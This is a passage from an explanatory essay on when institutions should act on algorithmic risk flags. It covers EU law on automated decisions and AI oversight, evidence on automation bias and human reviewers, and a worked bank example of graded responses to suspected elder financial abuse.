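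The college would still not know whom to tutor, though, and a court that set high bail could still cause the crime the classifier had correctly predicted. In these cases, the remedy is to make the target the difference an action would make to a person, rather than what will happen to them. This is still optimisation, but it needs experiments as well as records, and a model that does it well may not be the one that best predicts what will happen.

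Some people would object even to a system that knew the effect of every action. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, complained about telling a delinquent from a broken home that he has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport thought the chances depended on the pattern of the young man's own life. This is weak as a claim about prediction. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine well by pointing out that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no use either.

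Some also object on moral grounds that the young man should answer for what he has done, not for what people like him tend to do. Greater accuracy or a better target would not resolve this objection, because someone who holds it would refuse to jail him for a future crime even if the forecast were certain. The objection is strong against detention and punishment but much weaker against a phone call offering help, which takes nothing from him if the prediction is wrong.

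## Rules for acting on a flag

European law also treats a decision that could change someone's life differently from a lesser step such as a phone call. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The article would normally cover a system that stops someone's benefits by itself. It is less likely to cover one that puts a case on a caseworker's list, because the caseworker decides. The distinction is not always clear, though, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

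### What EU law requires now

Article 22 applies today, but the European Commission has proposed rewriting it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

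The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives more detail on what the person in charge must be able to do. Its oversight rules cover only systems classed as high-risk, which include some that police, courts and welfare agencies use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that supply the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive that rule for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

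The Act also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. It sets no number, but the provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. How useful that is depends on which metrics the provider picks. Even if the provider states sensitivity and the false-positive rate, each agency will have to work out the precision at its own base rate.

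Neither article applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists late technical standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. By October only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that it has since updated.

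The duty to train staff applies now, but the July amendment weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Whether people can do the supervising

Rules like these rely on people to spot a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents and argued that people mostly cannot do this. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

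Green argues that agencies can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Regulators have tried to close this loophole. The UK's data-protection regulator says that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely rubber-stamps it. But none of the documents that call for meaningful human involvement defines it precisely.

Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. He also cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system. If so, the AI Act's requirement that people can remain aware of the bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for reducing the bias as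 unevenly divided between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it.

Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, so there is reason to expect trouble when they ask the same staff to catch its errors.

Green's second complaint is that a rule requiring supervision shields a bad system from blame. In Detroit, the police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a bad mistake, but the chief and the vendors had given them a tool with a precision of about 4%.

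Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does change some, the court needed to know whether those changes are improvements.

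The field studies are a partial answer. Hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, a finding Green himself mentions as an exception. A later trial in Colorado found signs that teams with a score chose better than teams without one. Even poor supervision can be better than none. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong about half as often when a person was involved, though the cases may have differed.

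So people can sometimes supervise algorithms. The child-protection workers probably did reasonably well because they had information that the algorithm lacked or had misread, and they knew how to use it. Their results give little reason to expect the same of a moderator who has a few seconds and the same text as the classifier.

The reply is weaker against the complaint that supervision gives a system cover. Green points out that even perfect supervision wouldn't satisfy people who object to a system's purpose, and might make the system harder for them to stop. Good supervision is a fair answer to worries about error, but it has no bearing on whether the police should scan faces in the street at all.

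### Proof before use

Green would make agencies justify a system before they adopt it, first by explaining in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the algorithm would get a smaller role the less trustworthy it is and the more the decision depends on one person's circumstances. An agency that wanted staff to supervise the algorithm would have to show that they can, with experiments first on members of the public and then on the staff themselves. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

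If Michigan's agency had checked 50 of its automatic fraud findings before sending any out, it would have found about 42 wrong ones. Even a check that crude would probably have stopped the system.

The cases are harder when a system can be proven only through real use. The evidence from the Colorado trial, for example, came from decisions about thousands of real children, and a strict ban on unproven systems would have prevented the trial. It would make more sense to let an agency run a limited randomised trial once the system has passed its laboratory tests, and to require approval for both the trial and any wider use. One weakness of public approval is that most voters will never be flagged and may not mind a system that is hard on the few who are.

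### A second look needs new evidence

In the earlier example, 15% of the 5,850 flags were right. Suppose a reviewer checks them all, recognising 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly confirming 10% of the harmless ones, and her mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds of harm from 2:11 to 18:11, a probability of about 62%. If she simply copies the flag, the probability stays at 15%.

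| Who has to agree | Harmful cases confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed | Chance that a confirmed case is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, or a reviewer who copies | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| A reviewer who copies half the time | 855 | 2,723 | 24% |
| An independent reviewer | 810 | 495 | 62% |
| Two independent reviewers | 729 | 50 | 94% |

Copying half the time removes most of the benefit because there are so many false flags to approve. The table also shows that each extra reviewer who has to agree causes the agency to drop more cases of real harm. With two reviewers, it drops 171 of the 900 harmful cases that the classifier found.

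The last row is optimistic because two people who look at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake. The AI Act's requirement of separate confirmation is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless one of them has other information. Two experts reading a question about snake venom still can't see who asked it, so a phone call or a different set of records may help more than a third reader.

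An agency can't tell whether reviewers are copying the system just by counting how often they agree with it. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the independent reviewer in the example would confirm 22% of flags, while Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of matches with known abuse images and may have been just as careful. A better test is to mix in some cases known to be harmless, mark them as flagged, and count how many the reviewer confirms. Nobody should act on those cases.

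### What reviewers see, and when

Reviewers can be kept from copying the score by having them write down a judgement before they see it. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. The agency also gets a record of how well its reviewers judge without the score. However, the extra step takes time, and people may then defend what they wrote. In Douglas County, teams that reached a view first usually found reasons to dismiss a score that contradicted it. An agency should probably try this if its staff follow every flag, but not if they ignore the flags.

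Telling reviewers the classifier's precision is easy and would correct mistakes like the London officers'. But a reviewer who hears that 85% of flags are wrong may stop reading them properly. It may help to add that about 15 in 100 flagged cases are harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 unflagged cases. If possible, reviewers should get the precision for each score, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Even then they may not use it, since the caseworkers in Douglas County had percentages on the screen and talked only about the score.

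Reviewers should also see some unflagged cases. This reveals harmful cases the classifier missed, and if nobody marks which cases were flagged, reviewers can't just copy the flag. But adding as many unflagged cases as flagged ones would cut the share of harmful cases in the pile from 15% to about 8%, which makes them easier to overlook. Reviewing unflagged cases also means looking into people's affairs without a specific reason to.

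### Uncertain cases and unequal treatment

Deferral, in which the classifier gives a score only when it is fairly sure, has two possible problems despite seeming cautious. The experiment on clinicians suggested that people can read something into a missing score. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that classifiers are often less certain about people from groups that are rare in the data, so those people get a different kind of decision from everyone else.

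They measure the uncertainty of a predicted probability p by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. The system withholds any prediction whose entropy is above a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.9, for example, it withholds predictions between about 32% and 68%. The rule is the same for everyone, but a lender may have thin or patchy records for applicants from a group that banks used to turn away. More of their predictions may then fall in the withheld range, and they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get.

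Suppose a system withholds its prediction in 10% of cases for one group and 30% for another. If reviewers get 15% of cases wrong with a prediction and 25% wrong without one, their overall error rates are 16% for the first group and 18% for the second. If reviewers instead made fewer errors without a prediction, the second group would have the lower error rate. An agency therefore needs to measure their error rates with and without predictions before it assumes that deferring to reviewers is the safe option.

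Sargeant and colleagues prefer, on legal grounds, to show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. They think this is easier to justify under Britain's Equality Act 2010 because reviewers still see the prediction in every case. But they say it could still be unlawful discrimination, since the warnings would fall on the same groups, and that it may not lead to better decisions. Some of the uncertainty may come from a badly fitted model, and fixing the model would then be the better remedy.

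Entropy has another drawback for harm flags. A 15% risk has an entropy of only 0.61 bits, so the system would treat the case as fairly certain, even though it is right on the threshold for an agency that acts at 15%. It would be better to centre the uncertain range on the threshold for action than on 50%.

Checking for unequal deferral requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The July amendment to the AI Act helps by letting more organisations, including those that only use a system, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to look for bias.

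### Milder steps, notice and appeal

Graded responses follow from the rule for when to act, but they make it easy to take mild steps too often. Phoning everyone flagged in the running example would mean 4,950 needless calls, and five mild restrictions on one person can add up to a severe one that nobody had to justify. Grading also takes time, which is a problem when someone may be in immediate danger.

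Notice and appeal can bring in evidence that reviewers lack, because the person flagged often knows what the record leaves out. A denial alone is weak evidence, since guilty people deny things too, but a payslip can settle the matter. Green is sceptical of appeals that come after the decision. They leave the work to people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know that they can appeal or can't afford to, and the answer may come late. It is therefore better to ask for the person's side before any serious step, except when a warning would let someone destroy evidence or threaten a victim. Some steps, such as OpenAI's reports to the police, can't be undone, so they need a careful check beforehand.

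### One flag at a bank

An imaginary bank has a classifier that looks for relatives and carers who steal from elderly customers, and 15% of its flags are right. It flags the account of Mrs Hale, who is 81. Somebody has started withdrawing £300 twice a week with a second card, which belongs to her nephew, and £4,000 has gone to a new payee. The bank has decided in advance how sure it must be before each step:

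| Step | How many times worse a miss is than a needless step | Chance of theft needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone Mrs Hale | 50 | 2% |
| Hold the next transfer for a day | 4 | 20% |
| Block the nephew's card | 1 | 50% |
| Report the nephew to the police | 0.25 | 80% |

The last ratio is low partly because the block should already have stopped the losses, so a report prevents less.

The flag alone would justify the phone call but not the hold, so a reviewer first reads Mrs Hale's account in a pile of flagged and unflagged accounts, without knowing which are which. The reviewer marks it "suspicious". She used the same transactions as the classifier, and the bank's own checks show that her agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the chance of theft to 27%. The bank holds the next transfer and immediately tells Mrs Hale how to release it, in case it was for her rent. If the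 classifier had deferred because Mrs Hale's account was new, the same reviewer would have read it in the same pile, by the same deadline.

An employee then phones at a time when Mrs Hale is likely to be alone. He knows most of these flags are wrong, so he asks about the payments and doesn't accuse anybody. She says her nephew does her shopping with the card, but she can't explain the £4,000. If that answer is eight times as common among customers whose relatives are stealing from them as among other customers, the chance that she is being stolen from is now 74%. It is no higher than that because she may have forgotten what the payments were for. The bank blocks the card, makes sure she can still get her groceries, and asks whether it is safe to contact her nephew.

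She says it is, and the bank asks him about the money. If he produces an invoice for her new boiler, the bank lifts the block the same day and records the flag as false. But suppose he has no explanation and the payee is an account in his name. If that is five times as common in theft cases as in others, the chance of theft rises to about 94%, which is enough for a report. Because a report can't be withdrawn on appeal, a second employee first reviews the evidence without seeing the others' conclusions. Mrs Hale may not want the police involved, so someone should ask her before the bank calls them, unless she is in danger.
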